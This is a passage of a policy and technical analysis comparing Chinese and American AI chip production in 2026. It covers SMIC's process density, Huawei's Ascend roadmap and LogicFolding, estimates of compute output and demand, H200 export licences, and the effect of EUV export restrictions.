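The bill would also leave the White House with less to offer China. Suspending the affiliates rule showed that Trump was willing to trade tool controls for Chinese concessions, and ChinaTalk reports that the administration has considered loosening chip controls more broadly. As of mid-July, the administration hadn't taken a public position on the MATCH Act. The White House usually lobbies for changes while the two chambers reconcile their defence bills, and in 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove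 a measure on chip sales. This time the MATCH Act got through that stage with few changes.

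## Which chips China can make at the top end

China's leading AI chip of 2026, Huawei's Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, in large part because SMIC lacks EUV lithography. This lowers SMIC's yields. It also limits how well each die can perform, because SMIC can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC.

SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for Rubin. A die of the maximum size, about 850 mm², could hold 96 billion transistors on N+3 and 190 billion on N3P. Newer transistors also use less energy per operation, so a chip can run faster within the same power and cooling limits. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead in density through 2030, since both companies are moving to denser processes.

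Huawei was competitive when it had access to TSMC. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official who supports tight export controls, says Huawei's 2019 Ascend 910 was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese economist who also sees manufacturing, not design, as the main weakness.

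### The Kirin 9030 teardown

The density figure for N+3 comes from *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), which reports measurements of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, taken apart at SemiAnalysis's new teardown lab. The article also advertises the lab. It compares the processor with a cheap phone chip made on N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7 nm process that uses some EUV. N+3 was slightly denser, at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against 107.7 million.

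The Kirin's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's latest PC processors, which are made on its 1.8 nm-class 18A process. But these wires only make short connections inside a logic cell, the small standard block from which designers build circuits, and density depends on the area of the whole cell. Transistor gates are spaced 57 nm apart in both N+3 and N6. Cells are 228 nm tall in N+3 and 240 nm tall in N6, so an N+3 cell is 5% smaller. That accounts for the entire difference in density, even though SMIC's finest wires are 19% closer together than TSMC's.

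Intel's wires can be further apart because 18A delivers power from the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signals at the front. SMIC needs quadruple patterning for its finest wires, while TSMC's N6 needs only double patterning. SMIC's N+3 is therefore a very refined 7 nm process, with half the density of TSMC's 3 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) also describes it as a scaled version of 7 nm, significantly less dense than TSMC's or Samsung's 5 nm processes. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis compete for teardown customers, so their agreement is some evidence that this description is right.

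The Kirin is much further behind in power efficiency. Its fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, or more than five times as much per watt. Apple's better core designs explain some of the gap. Even Apple's M1 from 2020, made on TSMC's first 5 nm process, is 57% faster than the Kirin at about the same power. These are general-purpose cores, so the results don't measure how efficient an Ascend is.

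### The Ascend 950, the H100 and the B300

The speeds below are the companies' own specifications, in trillions of operations per second.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Early 2026 | Due in Q4 2026 | Since 2022 | Since 2025 |
| 8-bit speed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,979 | Not compared here |
| 4-bit speed | 2,000 | 2,000 | No 4-bit support | 13,500 |
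| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

The B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, but transistor density explains only a small part of that. Nvidia makes the B300 on a version of TSMC's 5 nm process, which is only about 20% denser than N+3. The B300 also has roughly twice as much logic silicon. Together, the higher density and extra silicon would make it about 2.6 times as fast. Circuit design, clock speed, power and other differences account for another factor of 2.6. Density will matter more in the comparison with Rubin, which uses 3 nm.

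Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's customers get 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. If the 950DT cost $30,000, Huawei's customers would get a third less bandwidth per dollar than Nvidia's. Prices include profit, so equal bandwidth per dollar wouldn't mean that Huawei's production costs are as low as Nvidia's for the same bandwidth.

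### Why Huawei chose smaller dies

Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm² each. Huawei probably made the dies smaller because it was switching from TSMC to SMIC, whose dies have more defects. At the defect rate used earlier, the smaller dies more than double the working silicon from each wafer.

Each Huawei 950 has 40% less logic silicon than a 910C. Its speed in H100-equivalents is about 36% lower, so Huawei gets almost the same speed from each square millimetre as before. Huawei gave up speed per chip to make more chips. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes smaller dies and advanced packaging as ways for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

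Huawei used some of the 950's chip area to make it easier to program. The 950 supports the programming style behind Nvidia's software, which older Ascend chips did not support.

### More silicon in each package

The simplest way to make a faster chip without denser transistors is to put more dies side by side. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in 2028, should have 3.6 times the 8-bit speed of the 950. Epoch AI expects it to use SMIC's next process, N+4, which would increase transistor density by about 20%. Ahmad and Wagner estimate a similar density by working out which features SMIC could still shrink. If nothing else improved, the 970 would need three times as much logic silicon as the 950, or six 400 mm² dies instead of two. A better circuit design or a higher clock speed would reduce the amount of silicon needed.

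The more parts a package has, the more likely its assembly is to fail. If each part had a 98% chance of being joined successfully (an illustrative figure), a package with two logic dies and four memory stacks would work 89% of the time, and one with six logic dies and eight memory stacks would work 75% of the time.

Larger packages don't get more computing power out of a wafer either. If the 970 needs three times as many dies, SMIC can supply only a third as many chips from the same wafers. But a larger package keeps more of the communication inside it, where it is fastest.

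Nvidia's packages will grow too. TSMC plans packages with 5.5 times the area of a maximum-size die in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028.

### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face. A signal that would have crossed a wide die can then take a short vertical route to the other layer. Shorter wires let the chip run faster or at a lower voltage, and they need fewer buffers, the small circuits that boost a signal along a long wire. Hybrid bonding joins the dies by connecting copper pads directly instead of through solder bumps, which fits far more connections into the same area.

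The first chip to use LogicFolding is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei launched in September 2026. It has more than 50 million bonds, spaced 1.5 micrometres apart, according to a Huawei briefing reported in 聯合新聞網's *華為首款邏輯折疊晶片量產 麒麟9050系列晶體管密度增53%*. Die photographs described in 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) support this count, since each die measures about 121 mm² and has room for about 54 million bonds at that spacing.

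Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the chip's upper die is made on the N+3 process and does most of the computing, while the lower die is made on the older N+2 process and holds cache and input/output circuits. Huawei and SMIC haven't confirmed the processes. About 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals through the lower die and take up about 8% of its usable area.

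Huawei says folding raised density from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip, boosting flagship mobile phone performance* (2026). Huawei gets the higher figure by counting the transistors in both dies and dividing by the area of one. Dividing by the area of both gives 119 million, less than before folding. Folding therefore saves space in the phone but uses more silicon per transistor, and SMIC's advanced wafers are already scarce.

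Huawei's figures also can't be compared directly with the 113 million and 224 million above. Huawei gives 155 million for the unfolded Kirin 9030, but Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million. Reducing Huawei's new figure in the same proportion gives about 174 million, which is still below N3P's.

Huawei reports that the folded chip's main processor cores use 41% less power at equal performance. According to Epoch AI, Huawei ran the folded chip at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts and the older one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. Power rises roughly in proportion to clock speed and to the square of voltage, so those settings alone would save about 39%. The new design helps because it can do the same work at the lower settings. Huawei also reports a 13% higher clock speed, but at 1.1 volts, so a user can't get both gains at once.

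Folding an AI chip is much harder. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds, and heat from the inner layer has to escape through the other one. Bonding whole wafers before cutting them also lowers yield, because the manufacturer can't match good dies with good dies. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of the two-die stacks will. At the same defect rate, only about 12% of stacks of 400 mm² dies would work, and about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid most of that loss.

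Huawei plans to practise folding on several more generations of phone chips before applying it to an AI chip, the Ascend 990, around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper, Highlighting LogicFolding Path*. It can buy many of the tools because US export controls don't explicitly cover most hybrid-bonding machines. The controls do cover some equipment for making vertical connections between layers, and Huawei would need more of those connections to stack three or more layers.

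Huawei wants its best chips to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's bid to rewrite the rules of chip scaling* (2026). Ahmad and Wagner convert this goal to 295 million transistors per square millimetre on their scale. They then apply Huawei's way of counting to AMD's MI450X, which also stacks dies, and get 460 million for 2026. Nvidia is expected to use a 1.6 nm-class process and stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, two years before Huawei's Ascend 990.

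### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei can also make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets. Their combined rated 4-bit speed equals that of about 1,200 B300s, which would fill 17 Nvidia racks.

In the network, 64 chips form a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods form the full system. Distant chips share links, so the system works best when software keeps most communication between nearby chips. It may suit "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised parts. Spreading these parts over many chips leaves each chip with less to store and run, and the messages between chips are small. But a larger system needs more optical links and power, and has more components that can fail.

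There is little evidence that these systems perform well in practice. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to Epoch AI. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 systems of 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). At 384 chips each, that would be at least 384,000 chips, which is plausible given how many 910Cs Huawei has made.

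Huawei also says that the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use, but it doesn't say how large the installed systems are. The system it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 accelerator cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. That is one pod, an eighth of the advertised maximum.

Its successor, the Atlas 960E, will have 4,096 chips and the same total 8-bit speed as a full Atlas 950, according to DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var* (2026). Huawei claims it will train large models up to 2.3 times as fast. If Huawei is comparing it with a full Atlas 950, the gain would have to come from better memory, networking or software.

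McGuire said that when he worked on this question in government, officials assumed China could link its chips without losing any performance. They still expected China to fall far behind, because linking chips doesn't increase the number it has.

### How many years behind

Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. It based this on an earlier version of Huawei's roadmap, which Huawei updated in September 2026. The update moves the Ascend 960DT to the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and doubles the 4-bit speed listed for the related 960PR.

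| Chip | Due | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory bandwidth | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 9.6 TB/s | Plan |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2.4 TB/s | Plan |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3,600 | 14,000 | 14.4 TB/s | Plan |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7,200 | 28,000 | 38.4 TB/s | Preliminary plan |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | Not compared here | 35,000 | 22 TB/s | Nvidia's specification |

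The size of the lag now depends on the measure:

- **8-bit arithmetic: more than four years.** The 960DT would be the first Ascend to match the H100. McGuire had expected Huawei to reach that level in late 2027.
- **4-bit arithmetic: about three years.** Epoch AI expected no Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, from late 2024, until the 970 in late 2028. The 960PR should now get there in the third quarter of 2027. The 970 would roughly match the B300 three years after its release, and the 980 would still be slower than Rubin.
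- **Memory bandwidth: a little over two years.** The 960DT would overtake Blackwell's 8 TB/s in early 2027.

Epoch AI's estimate still holds for arithmetic, though the 4-bit lag is now at the low end of the estimated range. Epoch also forecast that Nvidia's best chip would be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. That forecast is out of date if Huawei keeps to its new schedule, because it compares Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's 950. Rubin would be about nine times as fast as Huawei's 960DT and four times as fast as its 960PR.

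None of the Ascend speeds come from independent tests. Teardown companies have measured N+3 and the phone chips made on it, but the 950's speeds are Huawei's specifications, and the later Ascends, N+4 and folded AI chips are still plans. Huawei credits the improvements in the 970 and 980 to "Tau scaling", its name for reducing the time it takes to move and process data. This doesn't mean that either chip will use LogicFolding. Nvidia's plans can slip too, and it has reportedly delayed the denser racks for Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, to 2028.

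Launching the 960DT early also won't help much if Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each 960DT needs 288 GB, as much as three of the 96 GB 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to build in 2026, but is only twice as fast as one 950DT. If HBM remains the limit, switching to the 960DT would give Huawei a third less computing power from the same amount of memory.

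## Output and demand compared

Huawei will produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Customers in both countries want more chips than they can buy, but China's shortage is much worse, and Beijing has added to it. In November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government hadn't approved large-scale imports. Their rated computing power is two-thirds that of all the chips Huawei will make this year.

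### Output in 2026

Epoch AI's estimates show how a fourfold gap in chips becomes a gap of about twenty-five-fold in computing power.

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

The last ratio is the product of the other two. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei reaches at most 6% of Nvidia's computing power.

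Other estimates are similar or lower. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, put Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's 2026 testimony to the Senate in favour of tighter export controls, cites an estimate of 1–2% for 2026 from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

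| Estimate for 2026 | Chinese side | American side | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | Huawei, 1.5 million chips | Nvidia | 3.8% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Huawei, 240,000 chips | Nvidia | 0.5% |
| McGuire, high case | Huawei, 2 million chips | Nvidia | 4% |
| McGuire, median case | Huawei, 1 million chips | Nvidia | Under 3% |
| IFP, via Feith | Huawei | US production | 1–2% |

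McGuire's 5%, 4% and 2% come from his high case, which he considered very aggressive. He wanted to show that Huawei would fall behind even if it did far better than expected. The high case now looks less extreme, because its 800,000 chips for 2025 match Epoch AI's later estimate, and Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is halfway between McGuire's two cases.

Much of the remaining spread comes from memory. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM amount to about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Adding the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which don't need HBM, brings the total to 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2% of Nvidia's output. Stockpiled and smuggled HBM accounts for the rest of the 880,000.

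IFP's estimate for Huawei is 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. If two 4-bit operations count as one 8-bit operation, a B300 equals about 3.4 H100s, so the range is 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents. The top of that range is close to what Huawei could make with Chinese memory alone. IFP's figure for US production, 6.89 million B300-equivalents, converts to about 23 million H100-equivalents. That matches Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia, although "US production" sounds like a broader category. IFP's percentage is therefore lower because IFP expects Huawei to produce less.

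A full national comparison would also include Google, Amazon and AMD for the United States, and Cambricon, Alibaba and others for China. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026, and the four leading American designers together used over 90% in 2025. If the other three get as much computing power from each gigabyte of HBM as Nvidia does, American-designed output in 2026 is about 40 million H100-equivalents. If the other Chinese designers together add half of Huawei's output, China's total is 1.3 million, or about 3% of the American figure. Both assumptions are guesses, but China's share stays in the low single digits unless they are badly wrong.

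### Chips already in use

Estimates of the number of chips in data centres differ even more. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, or about three to one. In October 2026, ChinaTalk put the US total at more than 30 million H100-equivalents and China's at about 1 million, or about thirty to one.

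Both can be right because they count different things. CSIS counts accelerators without adjusting for their speed. Of China's 4.6 million, about 2.7 million are chips that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, and 1.9 million of those are H20s or similar chips. An H20 has less than a sixth of the arithmetic speed of an H100 or H200, so 1.9 million of them equal only about 300,000 H100s. ChinaTalk excludes these imports and counts only Chinese-designed chips in China.

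| Chips available to Chinese companies | CSIS, end of 2025 | ChinaTalk, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed, in China | 1.9 million chips | About 1 million H100-equivalents |
| Legally imported | 2.7 million chips | Left out |
| Smuggled | Left out | Left out |
| Rented abroad | Left out | Almost 1 million H100-equivalents, given separately |

CSIS's projection for China was also too high. CSIS expected Huawei to ship 1.9 million Ascend chips over 2024 and 2025, but Huawei shipped about 1.3 million. CSIS also assumed H20 sales that US restrictions partly blocked. Correcting for both would lower the Chinese total to roughly 3.3 million chips.

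ChinaTalk's figure for Chinese-designed chips may be a little low. The Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 add up to about 0.8 million H100-equivalents if a 910B, with one logic die, is half as fast as a 910C. Huawei's production in the first ten months of 2026 would add about 0.7 million, though some of those chips may not be running yet.

Smuggled chips belong in China's stock, since they are in Chinese data centres and work as well as legal ones. Feith cites an independent estimate that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all China's computing power. That implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. Adding up the separate sources gives a similar total: 800,000 from Ascends, 200,000 from H20s, 660,000 from smuggling, and 250,000 to 800,000 from the A800s and H800s that China bought before the US banned them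 in 2023.

Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, for example in Malaysia, are American-designed output, but they supply computing power to China. They should count towards what Chinese companies can use, but not towards what China owns or could keep in a crisis. In the ChinaTalk interview, Nicholas Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft says Washington has more leverage over rented chips than over owned ones, because it can cut off rented chips at any time.

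The US government is now using that leverage. Data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a US licence, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Nvidia has also reportedly stopped server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If the data centres don't get licences, China could lose much of the million chips' worth of computing power it rents after mid-February 2027.

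Chinese companies could use about 3.7 million H100-equivalents in October 2026: 2 million from before 2026, 0.7 million from new Ascend chips and 1 million rented abroad. That makes the American lead about eightfold. The Chinese total excludes chips smuggled in 2026 and the output of smaller Chinese designers, and including them would narrow the lead a little.

### What a "demand gap" can mean

People who say that a country is short of chips may mean any of three things:

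- **Unfilled orders:** customers would buy more chips at current prices, but sellers don't have them.
- **Shortfall from a target:** a government or company has less than it says it wants. China's goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a month creates a gap of this sort whether or not anyone has ordered the chips.
- **Shortfall from a rival:** a country has less than its competitor, even if all its own customers are satisfied.

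McGuire argues that China's shortage will get worse because demand for computing power grows exponentially while Chinese production grows more slowly. He is forecasting unfilled orders, but much of his evidence is about how far Chinese production falls short of Nvidia's. A country could produce far less than a rival and still meet its own demand if its companies had little money to spend on chips.

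### Unfilled orders in the United States

American companies have by far the largest supply of AI chips in the world, but still not enough to meet demand. Microsoft said in January 2026 that demand for its cloud services exceeded supply, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Amazon expected customers to commit to nearly all of its Trainium3 supply by mid-2026, and Google said even its eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use.

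Cloud companies have reasons to advertise strong demand, so prices are better evidence of it. Renting an H200 cost about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 and $4.00 a year later, although older chips normally get cheaper.

Nvidia had a reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells in late 2025, equal to nearly ten months of its sales that year. Big customers order well ahead, so not all of this was a shortage. Nvidia's reaction to the November rule on foreign data centres is a more recent sign of unmet demand. The investment bank Jefferies thought the rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in revenue next year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting. If both are right, unfilled orders elsewhere come to at least $44 billion.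 That is over a tenth of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at the rate of the quarter that ended in October, when it took in $107.6 billion.

Nvidia is betting that demand will last. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Long-term memory contracts account for most of the latest increase.

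TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for 3 nm wafers was three times what TSMC could make. At TSMC's capacity then, that would be about 375,000 wafers a month, more than the 210,000 TSMC plans for mid-2027. The real gap is probably smaller, because customers who expect to receive only part of an order may ask for more than they need. But TSMC was still short of wafers and advanced packaging in late 2026.

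### Unfilled orders in China

Export licence applications are the best measure of Chinese demand. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia and AMD applied to the US government to ship more than 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*. By comparison, Huawei will make 1.5 million slower chips in all of 2026.

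The applications could overstate demand. Chinese companies may have asked for more than they needed, expecting Washington to cut the number, and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee says two of the potential recipients were fake companies. IFP gives a lower figure. It says Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said China's AI chip market could reach about $50 billion in the coming years, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. That would pay for about 1.9 million H200s a year at $27,000 each, the reported price for Chinese buyers. Huang was lobbying for access to this market, so he had a reason to make it sound large. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have since ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that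 complies with US rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

Prices inside China also suggest a severe shortage. A server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in October 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, says traders in Shenzhen ask $3 million or more for a server with eight B300s, a newer chip that the US bans from China, compared with an estimated $500,000–600,000 in the United States. Some of the difference pays for the risk of smuggling, and the Shenzhen price rose from $2 million in two months as US enforcement tightened.

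Huawei can't make up the shortfall, so it rations its chips. In a leaked transcript of a May investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and got 16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is genuine. The transcript gives Huawei's total for the year as roughly 750,000 chips. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate but the same as Huawei's reported plan for the 950PR alone, so Liang may have been talking about only that chip.

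If the transcript is accurate, it also weakens one of CSIS's main arguments. CSIS thinks that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one developer, and that China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips. DeepSeek is one of China's best developers, and it got less than a sixth of that number from Huawei.

### Chinese demand in wafers

How many more wafers would Chinese factories need to replace the 3.4 million chips in the licence applications? A rough answer takes four assumptions:

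1. Every chip is an H200 and counts as one H100-equivalent. The AMD chips in the applications are somewhat faster, so this is slightly low.
2. Buyers would accept the same computing power in Ascend 950s. Each is about half as fast as an H100, so they would need 6.7 million.
3. Each Ascend has two 400 mm² dies, a wafer provides 50 good ones, and 80% of chips survive packaging, as in the earlier calculations.
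4. The factories have a year to make them.

That comes to 16.8 million good dies, or about 337,000 wafers a year (28,000 a month). Nikkei's sources put China's entire advanced output at under 20,000 wafers a month. Using Morgan Stanley's lower defect rate for 2025 reduces the 28,000 figure to about 20,000.

Memory would be a bigger obstacle. If all 6.7 million were 950DTs, Huawei would need 28 times as many sets of HBM as Epoch AI expects it to get from Chinese suppliers in 2026.

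The same method puts China's three gaps in one unit.

| China's gap | Compared with | Extra wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled orders | 3.4 million chips in licence applications | About 28,000 |
| Shortfall from a target | 100,000 advanced wafers a month | More than 80,000 |
| Shortfall from a rival | Nvidia's 2026 computing power | About 180,000 |

The target covers phone chips and other processors as well as AI chips, so Chinese factories could satisfy today's AI customers long before reaching the target. They could also do so while producing far less computing power than Nvidia. Demand would probably grow in the meantime. The applications cover only American chips that Chinese companies hoped to be allowed to buy.

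### What happened to the 750,000 licensed chips

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. In May 2026, news reports said Washington had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* multiplied the two figures to get 750,000, which is a theoretical maximum rather than a count of licensed chips. No chips had shipped by then.

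In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence records showing approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, of which almost 580,000 were Nvidia's, according to Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). The 75,000 limit doesn't fit the records well either. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent alone had permission to buy 150,000 chips. Some of those may have been AMD's.

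US records mark the licensed chips "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July the head of US export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

By then the main obstacle was China's state planning agency, which approves each purchase separately. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each in the summer, and several large internet companies had received similar numbers by November. The government wants companies to use Chinese chips for running models and to save the H200s for training.

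Regulators told buyers to keep most of their H200 allowance in Hong Kong, but the chips are of little use there. Running 500,000 H200s would take about 625 megawatts, and Hong Kong's data centres have about 581 megawatts in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s to China in November, without giving a reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would have brought in about $16 billion, so Nvidia probably hasn't recorded most of them as sold and may still own them.

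### How H200 sales affect both gaps

H200s could have filled a large part of the gap between China's output and demand. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. IFP thought the January export rule would allow at most about 1 million, which it put at four times China's own output for the year. On Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output, 1 million H200s would be only slightly more than a year's output. The 89,000 that Nvidia appears to have sold in the autumn quarter equal about 10% of that output.

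The effect of H200 exports on American customers depends on when Nvidia made the chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and few customers outside China were buying them, so IFP found only weak evidence that exporting those would leave Americans with fewer chips. Making new H200s could reduce US supply because they use the same type of HBM stack as the more powerful B200. IFP, which wants American customers to come first, estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay 75,000 B200s, and that the US would lose 1.7 units of computing power for each unit China gains.

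Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s for China in early 2026 before switching the capacity to Rubin. By IFP's ratio, that delayed about 190,000 B200s, or 425,000 H100-equivalents. The delayed chips are less than 2% of Nvidia's output for the year, while the 250,000 H200s would have equaled 28% of Huawei's output. But most of the H200s built for China never got there, so Chinese companies gained very little even though American customers waited longer for chips.

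## Whether the restrictions hold China back, and for how long

The tool restrictions almost certainly reduce the number and quality of the AI chips China makes, but they only partly explain why it trails the United States. China will probably need ASML's machines for most of its advanced chips until at least the early 2030s. It is harder to say whether the benefits of a tighter ban would outweigh its drawbacks, because the benefits depend on how much AI matters in those years.

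A supporter of tighter restrictions has to believe that they reduce Chinese output, that China can't soon replace the restricted tools, that tightening wouldn't backfire, and that the benefit of delaying China outweighs the restrictions' drawbacks.

### The effect on output

Some of the best evidence that the restrictions work comes from three people familiar with a secret Chinese project to build an EUV machine. They said the restrictions had slowed China for years and held back Huawei's advanced chip production, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025).

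China would still be behind without the restrictions. TSMC is 13 years older than SMIC and had revenue of $122 billion in 2025, compared with SMIC's $8 billion in 2024. Before 2020, Huawei had TSMC make its best chips in Taiwan, even though SMIC was in mainland China. When the US cut Huawei off from TSMC, SMIC gained its most important advanced customer, so that restriction probably raised China's advanced output.

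SMIC also loses chips to inexperience. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with immersion machines, as SMIC does now, so the lack of EUV can't explain why SMIC does worse than TSMC did then. At the defect rate used earlier for TSMC's new process, 59% of 400 mm² dies would work. Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with DUV at about 40%, against a usual 80%, according to a December 2026 article in the Hindustan Times that opposes the MATCH Act. They don't give a die size, but 40% is about what the earlier estimates imply for SMIC's 400 mm² dies.

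On these numbers, SMIC could raise its yield from 40% to 59% without EUV. It would need practice and better supporting tools, some of which the US also restricts. The comparison with TSMC's first 7 nm process is a little unfair to SMIC, because SMIC's newest process, N+3, uses quadruple patterning and is harder to run. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) attributes low yields to both the limits of DUV and the newness of N+3. It concludes that N+3 wouldn't be viable for data-centre chips, which looks too pessimistic now that Huawei reportedly uses N+3 for its latest Ascend chips.

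Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what China would have made with EUV machines, but a rough one is possible. SMIC was making 7 nm chips by 2022, about four years after TSMC. If the Dutch had allowed the 2019 sale and SMIC had kept the same lag, it would have had a 5 nm EUV process by about 2024. TSMC's 5 nm process is roughly 20% denser than N+3. Combined with a rise in yield from 59% to 80%, that density would give 1.6 times as much working logic per wafer, or 2.4 times if EUV is credited with the whole rise from 40% to 80%. With these gains, Huawei's 2026 output would be 6–9% of Nvidia's computing power instead of about 4%.

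This assumes that SMIC processes the same number of wafers and that Huawei has enough memory, which it doesn't. The gain could have been larger, because one EUV exposure replaces several rounds of etching and deposition, which would have freed SMIC's other machines to process more wafers. Either way, the EUV ban alone accounts for a small part of today's gap.

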